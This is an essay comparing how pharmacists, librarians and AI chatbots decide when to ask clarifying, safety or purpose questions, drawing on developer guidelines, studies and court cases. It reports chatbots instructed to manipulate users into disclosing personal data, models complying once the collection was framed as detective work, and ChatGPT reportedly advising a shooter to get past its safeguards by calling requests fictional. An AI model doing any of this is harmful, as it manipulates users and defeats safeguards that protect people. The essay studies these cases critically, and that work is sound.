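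The student might be writing a paper on assisted dying, and the librarian can't tell. But the librarian can ask whether she is all right, which is a safety question, and give her the number of a crisis line. A student who is only writing a paper loses a few seconds and may feel slightly awkward. If the student says she is thinking of killing herself, the librarian should stop looking for the book, stay with her and get help.

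## What AI models ask now

A librarian asked for a suicide manual can look at the student in front of her before deciding what to ask, but a company that makes an AI model has to decide in advance for all its users. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published some of those decisions.

### When developers want a question

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what someone wants.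 A model that remembers that a user has a dog has less need to ask what she wants to know about poisonous plants, but it could wrongly assume that her next question about poison concerns the dog.

The revision also changed some default behavior, according to the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar". The October 2025 version is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though some of its details may be out of date.

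In that version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model should first look for the missing information in the conversation or in outside sources. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task anyway and tell the user what else would help. OpenAI considered trivial questions a waste of the user's time and preferred a stated assumption that the user could correct. Its examples include these:

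| Request | Response OpenAI wanted | What a wrong guess would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester | Very little, because the user can correct it |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the user's history shows it | A long list of the wrong players |
| A Valentine's Day card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | A generic card |
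| A translation of some computer code, with nothing but code in the reply | Translate it and state the assumption in a comment | A small correction to the code |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medicine | Possibly the wrong drug |

All of these are need questions. The one about the pill also protects the user, and OpenAI listed guessing that the pill was ibuprofen as a violation. A pharmacist would go on to ask who was taking the pill and what else they took, but the example ends after the model asks for the name.

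OpenAI wanted models to be more cautious when they can act for the user, for example by sending email or spending money. If someone asks for help clearing out an inbox, the model should show a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any, and offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them. But if the model asks for confirmation too often, the user may start approving everything without reading it.

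Anthropic has published the *system prompt* for Claude's apps, the instructions it places before each conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), in the version dated September 1, instructs Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. Anne Lipow similarly suggested that librarians answering questions by chat send a tentative answer and a neutral question in one message.

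Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document about the character and values the company wants Claude to have, tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it counts asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks as overcaution. Both companies therefore want their models to answer first in most cases and to ask only when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

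### Requests that could have several motives

OpenAI told its models to assume the innocent reading when a request had both innocent and harmful ones. Someone who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade their own shares. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get a list of common ones, without detailed instructions. The model should refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting.

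The model responds differently because the user says he owns a shop, although it can't check this. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could use the same list, but considered this misuse by the person, for which it could act against his account. It thought it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone might abuse.

On more dangerous subjects, a good reason for asking makes no difference. OpenAI allowed its models to describe methamphetamine generally, including its ingredients and dangers, but not to give a recipe with quantities and temperatures, even to someone who asked out of historical interest. Anthropic tells Claude to decline technical details that would help someone make a weapon "regardless of how the request is framed". Asking the user's purpose would be pointless in such a case, because a chemistry teacher and a criminal would get the same refusal whatever they answered.

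For the cases in between, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. Some information is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one person in a million would misuse it. Other requests are fine to answer even if most of the people asking mean badly, because they could do little harm with the answer. A librarian could have thought about Hauptman's question this way, considering the novelists and the rare bomber together instead of guessing which one he was.

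The constitution also lets Claude consider reasons that a user volunteers. A reason can make an innocent reading more likely even without proof, and a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what happens. This may be a reasonable way to divide blame, but it doesn't make lying to Claude any harder.

In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal cell phone number. The model declines, gives the number of the mayor's office, and offers to help the user get in touch through official channels if they explain what the contact is about. No explanation would get the user the private number, so in this reference's terms the model is asking a need question, like a librarian asking what a patron hopes to do with some books on divorce.

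Both companies also use partial answers. In September 2025, OpenAI switched its models to a style of refusal it calls "safe completion", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The model gives whatever help it safely can and leaves out the dangerous part. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to give someone who asks about illegal drugs the signs of an overdose and any dangerous interactions, but no dosing protocols.

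The prompt tells Claude to handle questions about suicide somewhat as a careful librarian might. If someone asks for research, Claude should end its answer with a note that the subject is sensitive and an offer to help find support. A student writing a paper can ignore the offer, which is easier for her than answering a question about how she is. If the user has mentioned distress and then asks about bridges or medications, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress instead.

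### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

These documents describe what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec, with another model as the grader. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These totals combine clarifying questions with the other behaviors tested, from honesty to writing style, so they don't measure how often a model asks when it should.

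In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied clarifying questions using 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models each took two tests, one in which they had to answer the questions and one in which they had to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

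Most of the models were fairly good at judging whether a question was ambiguous, often recognizing 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they had to respond to the questions, they nearly always answered without asking anything. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

The study came out in May 2026 but tested models that were already old, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, so the 5% figure may not hold for the assistants people use now. The instruction to answer may also have made the models less likely to ask questions.

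"Recognizing" may also overstate what the models did, because many of them labeled clear questions ambiguous too. A model that labels every question ambiguous will be right about all the ambiguous ones. GPT-4, by contrast, classified about 90% of the clear questions correctly but missed most of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but they asked for clarification even less often. A passage can list every actress who has played Annie without showing which version the user has in mind. The models seem to have treated questions as clear because the passages contained answers.

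Su and Cardie suspect that models often skip the question because of how they are trained. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and if raters prefer responses that answer over responses that ask, the models will learn to answer. The experiment did not test this explanation. The Canadian library students found that librarians in online chats also often skip the question, and those librarians have had no such training.

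### Telling a model to ask

A developer can use the system prompt to instruct a model to ask more questions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the effect of system prompts by giving 13 models the same requests under 72 prompts, grouped into eight families. One family told the model to answer directly, another to refuse unsafe requests, and a third to clarify unclear ones. A typical prompt in the third family allowed one short question, and only if the missing information could change whether the model should help.

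With the prompts to clarify, 47.4% of the responses were clarifying questions, compared with 32.3% with the other seven families of prompts. The models did not get better at refusing unsafe requests while still answering safe ones.

To measure this, the researchers borrowed two quantities from *signal detection theory*, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. *Discriminability*, written *d′*, is how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The *response criterion*, written *c*, is how readily it refuses at all, and a lower value means that it refuses more. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

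- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. Its *d′* is about 2 and its *c* is 0. The developer tells it to be more careful, and it now refuses 93% of unsafe requests but also 31% of safe ones, almost twice as many as before. Its *c* has fallen to about −0.5, but its *d′* is still about 2 because the model is no better at telling the two groups apart. Similarly, a librarian who became more suspicious of everyone would turn away more dangerous and innocent people without getting better at distinguishing them.

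The real prompts largely had this effect. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. Detailed rules also made the models refuse more, but the average *d′* rose only from 2.36 with vague prompts to 2.41 with the most detailed ones. With prompts to clarify, *d′* was 2.28, slightly lower than the 2.46 with prompts to answer directly.

That small difference doesn't show that asking makes a model worse at recognizing danger. The calculation counts only refusals, so responding to a dangerous request by asking what the user is trying to do scores the same as providing the instructions. A prompt that turns refusals into questions can therefore lower *d′* even if the model recognizes danger as well as before.

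The researchers also judged only one response to each request, and nobody replied to the models' questions. The study therefore measured how a prompt changes a model's first response, but not whether a user's answer would help the model tell the dog owner from the poisoner. The experience of pharmacists selling codeine suggests that it often wouldn't.

The 32.3% figure also isn't the rate at which models ask without a special prompt. About three-quarters of the requests tested how models handle conflicting instructions, which rarely come up in ordinary conversations. These differences probably explain much of the gap between this rate and the 5% that Su and Cardie found.

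The newest models in the study were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, the researchers tested each on only 28 to 30 requests, while most of the older and smaller models faced 850 in the same analysis. Only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe, so under any one prompt, refusing one more of them would raise the refusal rate for unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of sorting the responses into types. A person checked 105 responses from the three newest models and agreed with the automated labels on 72.

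### Answering several readings at once

A model can sometimes avoid the choice between guessing and asking. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible meanings of a request and answer each one in the same response. They used reinforcement learning, giving the models higher rewards for responses that covered more of the valid answers. The trained models covered more valid answers than the comparison methods, both in answering questions and in turning requests into database queries.

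For "Who played Annie?", such a response would name the actress in each version. The user can immediately find the one they meant without writing a second message, which helps because people seem to find it tiresome to type explanations to chat librarians.

The method becomes less attractive as the number of readings grows. In Su and Cardie's sample, each ambiguous question had an average of 4.3 narrower versions. An answer can name four actresses in one sentence, but if it gave four sets of instructions for a tax form, the user would have trouble finding the right one. A list also can't help when the missing fact is particular to the user. The man with the unpaid wages wouldn't have learned what to write on his form unless one of the readings happened to mention tips.

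The method also doesn't settle what to do when one reading of a question is dangerous. A model asked which garden plants can kill could cover keeping a dog safe, treating a child who has eaten berries, and getting the details of a poisoning right in a novel. If it added a reading for someone who wants to poison a neighbor, it would still have to decide whether to answer that one. The sensible course is a partial answer that covers the innocent readings and leaves out anything only the poisoner would need.

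### How users react to partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The responses ranged from flat refusals to partial answers that gave general information without the details someone would need to act on it. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's reason for asking made very little difference to the ratings.

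In 2025, the researchers also examined nine models and found that the models rarely gave partial answers unprompted. The automated scoring systems that developers use in training also tended to score such answers too low. OpenAI's move to safe completion in September of that year was a step toward what the researchers recommend.

Users' reactions, like library patrons' satisfaction, are a limited guide. A parent whose child has eaten berries might rate a general account of plant poisons highly and still not know whether to call an ambulance. The study shows that partial answers annoy people less than refusals do, which is useful to know when the model is going to withhold something anyway.

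### Questions about health

AI models come closest to the pharmacist's work when they give health advice. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test from May 2025, scores models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 doctors. One of its seven themes, *context seeking*, covers whether the model notices that important information is missing and asks for it. Models at the time were better at sending people to emergency care than at seeking context.

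HealthBench grades the model's last message in each conversation. Like the pharmacy studies that scored staff on a checklist, it can reward a good question but can't show whether the model would use the reply well.

Trials with real people come closer to measuring the outcome that matters. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

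When the researchers gave the full descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who talked to the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to seek care.

Part of the trouble was that people left out details. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache might type only that their head hurts, and the model would suggest something ordinary. A doctor or a well-trained pharmacist would ask how quickly the pain came on. Participants also failed to pick up correct suggestions that the models had made. The models in the trial, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may get more information from their users. The trial also didn't compare models that asked many questions with models that asked few, so it can't show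 how much asking better questions would have helped.

Suppose the 70-year-old woman who takes apixaban asks an AI model how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore knee. A model that follows Claude's prompt would try to answer before asking anything. If it gives the usual dose and then asks about other medicines, she may close the app and take the tablets without reading the question.

The model could instead start with a condition: "Don't take ibuprofen if you use a blood thinner such as apixaban or warfarin." Like an answer that covers several readings of a question, this takes no extra message, and it lets her keep her medical history private. But she has to notice the warning and know that it applies to her, which is harder if the model lists ten conditions or if she knows her tablets only by a brand name. In her case a direct question before the dose is safer, because a wrong guess could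 put her in the hospital and her answer would change the advice.

An AI with better access to medical facts will still need to ask that question. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced versions of its models for healthcare developers that can search an index of medical evidence, according to Releasebot. Such a search could find every study of ibuprofen and bleeding, but it couldn't show that this woman takes apixaban. If search results affect these models the way Wikipedia passages affected the older ones, the models might even ask her fewer questions.

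## Which questions carry over to an AI

A model can borrow a question from the pharmacy by asking the woman with the sore knee about blood thinners, or from the library by asking her what she would like to know about poisonous plants. Some pharmacists' and librarians' questions work less well in a chat, because a chatbot gives people something different, has less evidence about who they are and leaves a different kind of record.

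| Point of comparison | Pharmacist | Librarian | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | A medicine, often in a limited quantity | Books, articles and help with searching | Advice written for the person's own case, and sometimes actions such as sending an email |
| What is visible of the person | Face, voice and behavior, and sometimes past purchases | Face and voice at the desk, only text in a chat | Usually only text, plus any earlier chats the company has stored |
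| Power to verify | Can inspect documents and, in some places, a shared record of sales | Can check a library card, but rarely needs to | Can't check most of what users type, though the company can arrange an age check |
| Legal duty | The law sets conditions for many sales | Almost no duty to ask anything | Few rules about what to ask, but victims of a shooting are suing one company for negligence |
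| Confidentiality | A professional duty, though police can consult some registers | A professional duty, which most US states back with a law | Mainly the company's own privacy policy |
| Referral | Can send the customer to a doctor, or phone the doctor | Can pass the patron to a specialist or another library | Can suggest a service, but usually can't tell whether the user contacts it |
| Trying again after a refusal | Another pharmacy, unless a shared record blocks the sale | Another library, or the internet | A new chat or another company's model, within seconds |

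A chatbot's advice can fit one person's case much more closely than a library book does, so a wrong assumption about that person can do more damage. That gives a chatbot a reason to ask more safety questions than a librarian would. Questions about purpose carry over less well, because someone whose explanation is rejected can start a new chat and type a more convincing one.

### What happens to the answers in a chat

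A librarian can answer a question without writing anything down, but ChatGPT saves a conversation until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless security or the law requires the company to keep it longer. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. A woman who mentions apixaban when she asks about ibuprofen therefore leaves a small health record that she may never think to delete.

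A court can also override a deletion. In 2025, during a lawsuit by The New York Times and others, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that this duty ended on September 26, 2025, but that the company would keep storing some chats dating from April to September.

American courts have so far given chats less protection than many users might expect. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out how he might defend himself. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these chats, so the government didn't need Anthropic's copies. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. The judge reasoned that Heppner could not reasonably expect the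 chats to stay confidential, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose chats to third parties, including regulators.

The ruling comes from one trial court and concerns legal privilege. Rakoff also suggested the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. But the argument from the privacy policy could apply just as well to a person who types in a list of medicines. OpenAI has made a similar argument. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company telling a court that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

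In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled on December 3 that the chats should become public five days later, apart from those about making weapons. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, but the judge found that it had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against disclosing people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The case is unusual because the user is dead and the press had already published many of the chats, so it would be a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary user's chats in a divorce.

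Most users will never have a government read their chats in this way. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of chats in the second half of 2025. The company disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. Anthropic received two such requests in the same period and provided data for both. Content requests to OpenAI almost doubled to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*. That is still a tiny number compared with the more than 800 million people who, by an estimate Rakoff cites, use one leading AI platform each week.

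Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI can also release data without a court's involvement when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Private parties to a lawsuit can request chats too, and OpenAI (2026) promises to tell the user first where it legally can.

The average user, then, loses little privacy by answering one more question in a chat. A few could lose a great deal, such as a person in a custody dispute who has told a chatbot about a drinking problem. A model can reduce the risk by asking for less. For the ibuprofen question, it can ask "Do you take a blood thinner?" instead of "Please list your medical conditions and medicines," which collects a good deal of information it won't use.

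### Age checks

OpenAI does check its users' ages, though mostly without asking them. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported in January that the company was starting to predict which accounts belong to people under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the system draws on the times of day when someone uses the account, how old the account is and the age the person gave at signup. If it flags the user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks material such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay.

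An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can upload an ID or take a selfie through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the picture within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age. This is similar to a librarian looking at a driver's license and handing it back, except that Persona can keep a copy for up to a week.

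Predicting a user's age from their habits is the kind of inference that the American Library Association tells librarians to avoid, but it means most adults never have to show a document. Whether the company predicts age or checks documents, it learns nothing about the user's intentions. A 16-year-old who has swallowed too many tablets needs emergency advice as much as an adult does, so no one should have to pass an age check to get it.

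### Chatbots designed to draw people out

Chat users may also answer too readily. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by giving three open models four different sets of instructions:

- The *benign* version simply chatted.
- The *direct* version asked for personal information at every turn.
- The *user-benefit* version helped first and then asked.
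- The *reciprocal* version also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The researchers did all this without retraining the models. The models refused when told outright to collect personal details, but complied when told to act as detectives building a profile. The researchers then randomly assigned 502 people to one chatbot each and let them talk about whatever they liked. The participants learned the study's real purpose only afterward.

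King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that malicious chatbots got people to disclose up to 12.5 times as much information. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of these chatbots disclosed personal data. In a separate comparison, only 24% did so on a form that offered a more personalized chat in return.

The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most information, but people expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Forty people admitted to giving false details, which the researchers confirmed, and 33 of them had talked to one of these two versions.

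The reciprocal version collected less data than those two but far more than the benign one. None of its users reported discomfort, and they were no more likely to report giving fake data than users of the benign version. They also saw it as less of a privacy risk than the other malicious versions.

Designers should not make every question warm, even though warm questions get truer answers than blunt ones. People who felt at ease with the reciprocal chatbot were still giving their details to a system built to collect them. A user's willingness to answer is therefore poor evidence that the question was justified, and the designer has to account for a loss of privacy that the user may not notice.

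The complaints are more helpful. One participant was thinking of changing jobs and expected to be asked about skills. The chatbot instead asked for a name and age, and the participant had to repeat the original request to return to the subject. People who disliked the questions generally wanted help with their problem first, and relevant follow-up questions.

The participants were paid volunteers, and the models were already old and fairly small. The comparison with the form is also a little unfair, because people saw the form before the chatbot had done anything for them. But the largest model in the experiment extracted the most information, so we shouldn't assume that newer models would extract less.

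### A test for whether to ask

Decision theorists have a standard way to decide whether a piece of information is worth its price. Applied to a chatbot, it says that a question is worth asking if the expected value of acting on the answers exceeds that of the best action without them by more than the cost of asking:

Σ*ᵣ* *P*(*r*) · max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*) | *r*] − max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*)] > *C*

- *r* is a reply the user might give, which could be a lie or no reply at all, and Σ*ᵣ* adds up over all the possible replies.
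- *P*(*r*) is the probability of that reply.
- *a* is an action open to the assistant, such as answering in full, answering in part, adding a warning or refusing.
- *U*(*a*) is the value of what happens after that action, for the user and everyone else.
- E[*U*(*a*)] is the average of that value over everything the assistant doesn't know, and E[*U*(*a*) | *r*] is the same average once it has the reply.
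- max*ₐ* means choosing the action for which the average is highest.
- *C* is the cost of asking, which includes the user's time, lost privacy and the people who give up.

A question is of no use if the same action is best whatever the user replies. For example, a pharmacist should sell the morning-after pill whatever the customer says about their relationship, and an AI should refuse to give a methamphetamine recipe whatever the user's reason for wanting it.

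The next two cases and all their numbers are invented. Each case has 1,000 users, and reading and answering a question takes a user 1 unit of effort.

In one case, the users ask how much ibuprofen they can take for a sore knee. If the model asks whether they take a blood thinner, 45 say yes, and it steers them to a safer painkiller. This spares those 45 users an average of 100 units of harm each, or 4,500 in total. Asking the question causes 1,000 units of harm, so the net benefit is 3,500 units.

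In the other case, 1,000 users ask how much of a poisonous plant would kill a person, and the model asks why they want to know. Two of them mean harm, and each has a 10% chance of admitting it. Another 50 are honest but leave without an answer because the question offends them or their reason is private. The answer would have been worth 20 units to each of them.

| | Safety question | Purpose question |
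|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading and answering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of driving off honest users | 0 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected number of people it identifies | 45 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Harm it must prevent per person identified to break even | About 22 units | 10,000 units |

The purpose question is worth asking only if each detection prevents more than 10,000 units of harm. A murder might well be that bad on a scale where a serious risk of bleeding is 100 units. But on average, 1.8 of the two dangerous users would still go undetected.

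Say each of the two dangerous users would cause 20,000 units of harm. Asking the question prevents 4,000 units and leaves 36,000. Suppose the model instead tells everyone which plants are dangerous and what to do about poisoning, but leaves out the lethal amounts. If each of the 998 honest users loses 2 units because of the omission, the total loss is 1,996, almost the same as before. Since everyone gets the same answer whatever their reasons, this policy affects both dangerous users and could prevent up to 40,000 units of harm.

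That calculation assumes the two can't easily find the amounts elsewhere. If they can, both policies burden the honest users and achieve little. Limiting the answer makes most sense when the missing detail is hard to find and few honest people need it.

The ibuprofen case also has a problem, because it compares asking the question with giving only the dose. The best action without asking might be to give the dose with a warning about blood thinners. If that warning alone would protect 40 of the 45 people, asking would help only five more, a benefit of 500 units against a burden of 1,000. If the warning would protect only 20, asking would help 25 more, a benefit of 2,500 units, and the question would be well worth asking. A company could find out which estimate is closer to the truth by showing some users the warning and others the question.

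### Five requests

The questions below are the ones the test tends to favor or reject for five ordinary requests.

| Request | Worth asking | Not worth asking | When to answer with a warning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol can I give my daughter? | How old is she, and what strength is the medicine? | Are you her mother? | An adult asks about the usual dose for a headache |
| Can I take ibuprofen with apixaban? | Have you already taken any? | What is the apixaban for? | Immediately, because the user has named both drugs |
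| Which poison could the killer in my novel use? | When is the story set, and does anyone find out? | Are you really writing a novel? | The plot needs the symptoms but not the amount |
| How do I pick a lock? | What kind of lock is it? | Is it your lock? | The user wants to know how picking works |
| How can I get my mother's medical records? | Which country is she in, and can she give permission herself? | Why do you want to see them? | The user wants only a general explanation |

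Before a model can safely tell a parent how much paracetamol to give a child, it needs to know the child's age and the strength of the medicine. It could instead list a dose for every age and strength, but a tired parent might read the wrong line. Saparina and Lapata allow for up to five readings of a request and suggest that a question may work better beyond that, and a list of children's doses could easily have more than five entries. It is also worth asking whether the child has had anything else containing paracetamol that day.

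Asking whether the user is the girl's mother would achieve nothing, since the dose is the same if a babysitter gives it. If the user writes that the child has just drunk half the bottle, the model should give emergency advice before asking anything. OpenAI lists easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" among its commitments to ChatGPT users, and a question that delays such advice works against that commitment.

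A question about an adult's headache is different, because one dose suits most adults. The model can state that dose, along with the daily limit and a warning about cold remedies.

A user who asks about taking ibuprofen with apixaban has already mentioned the blood thinner, which the woman with the sore knee left out. The model should advise against the combination straight away. It can then ask whether the user has already taken any ibuprofen, because the answer changes the advice. Someone who took one tablet an hour ago mainly needs to know the signs of bleeding, while someone who already has those signs needs urgent medical care.

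"What is the apixaban for?" would matter to a doctor thinking of changing the prescription, but here the advice is the same whether the user takes it for an irregular heartbeat or a clot in the leg.

When a user asks for a poison for a novel, the answer depends a good deal on the book's setting. A Victorian poisoner could count on a doctor mistaking arsenic poisoning for an ordinary stomach illness, though chemists had a sensitive test for arsenic from 1836. A modern poisoner would have to allow for hospital laboratory tests. The model can explain the symptoms, how a doctor might be misled and how the detective might find out. It can leave out the exact dose because readers of a crime novel don't need it.

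Anyone can say yes when an AI asks whether they are really writing a novel, and the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that this answer is weak evidence. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT itself had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press. If calling a request fiction unlocks dangerous detail, asking about fiction only shows people what to type. A better policy is to give the same partial answer to everyone who claims to be writing a novel, whether or not the claim is true.

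The possible harm is smaller with lock picking, since a burglar who can't pick a lock can break a window. Plenty of people pick locks as a hobby, and others have lost their keys. The model can explain how the pins in an ordinary lock work, mention that picking can damage the lock, and suggest practicing on one the user owns. It would learn little by asking "Is it your lock?", because a burglar would also say yes, and someone who truthfully says no might be helping a neighbor.

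If the user seems to be in a hurry, it is worth asking whether anyone is shut inside, because a parent whose toddler is locked in a hot car should call the emergency services rather than try to open the lock.

**Someone else's medical record.** This request could harm someone who isn't in the chat. But explaining how to apply for a record doesn't release it, because the hospital still has to check who is asking and whether the patient has agreed. The rules depend on the country and on whether the mother can give permission, is too ill to do so or has died, so the model needs those details but not her name or diagnosis.

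An identity check works if a clinic connects the model to its patient files, because the clinic has records to compare the person's details with. Asking "Are you her son?" would still be useless, since anyone could say yes. The clinic should require a login and a record of the mother's permission, and its software should check both before the model can open any files.

Some requests don't require the model to ask anything. If a man asks how to guess his ex-wife's password for a hospital website, the model should refuse, whatever his reason. It could add that he can ask a lawyer how to request records through a court.

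### Objections to the test

The arithmetic for the purpose question counts only people who admit they mean harm. Others might give up when a chatbot asks what they are planning. Suppose each of the two dangerous users has a 10% chance of admitting it and a 40% chance of giving up. The question then stops one of them on average. The harm each success must prevent falls from 10,000 units to 2,000, which would greatly strengthen the case for asking.

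A question's deterrent effect is less likely to last in a chat than at a pharmacy that shares its records. Someone who leaves one conversation may still go ahead with the plan. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, and she opened another. A question might still deter someone acting on impulse, particularly if they think a person will read their reply. Honest users would worry about that too, much as the woman who asked a Brooklyn librarian about a Communist Party congress did.

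A question about reasons can also reveal distress, and in this case the objection is largely right. Imagine that 1,000 people ask how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous, and that 100 of them are thinking of suicide. If 30 say so when the model asks, and connecting each of them with help is worth 200 units, the gain is 6,000 units. Even with the same 2,000-unit loss as the earlier purpose question, asking would be well worth it.

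A direct safety question, such as "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?", should often do this job better than "Why do you want to know?" But some people who would answer no to the direct question might respond to "What's been happening?" That question is reasonable as long as the model provides crisis contacts and overdose advice however the person replies. A person who has already taken the tablets shouldn't have to explain herself to learn that she needs to go to a hospital.

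The reciprocal chatbot's methods would also work best in such a conversation, but the record could do the most damage there. The AI needs to ask whether the person is in danger now, whether she has taken anything and whether someone is with her, but it doesn't need to ask where she works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's parental controls can notify parents when the system detects acute distress, which may give teenagers a further reason to hold back. A parent may be the best person to help, but a teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop answering honestly.

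Another weakness is that the test assesses each question separately. Five questions can each pass and still make a bad interview, because later answers often repeat some of what earlier ones revealed and users lose patience as the list grows. A designer should therefore start with the most valuable question and apply the test again after each reply, which is close to how Rutter wants pharmacists to reason.

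The test also adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. The 50 honest users whom the purpose question drove away probably included a disproportionate share of people with something to keep private, such as an illness or an abusive partner. A question can pass the test and still regularly drive away the same group, so a company should look at who leaves as well as how many.

Nobody can measure harm in these units, and a designer who wants a particular result can choose numbers that give it. The break-even figures are harder to abuse. A person who favors the purpose question has to argue that each detection prevents more than 10,000 units of harm, or show that more than 10% of dangerous users would admit their purpose. Evidence might at least disprove the second claim.

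Finally, the formula depends on the assistant acting on what it learns. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". On that description, the user had volunteered much of what the assistant would have learned by asking a safety question. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT nevertheless responded to requests for violent sexualized fantasies. Asking a safety question adds to the record but protects no one if the model carries on in the same way after such a reply.
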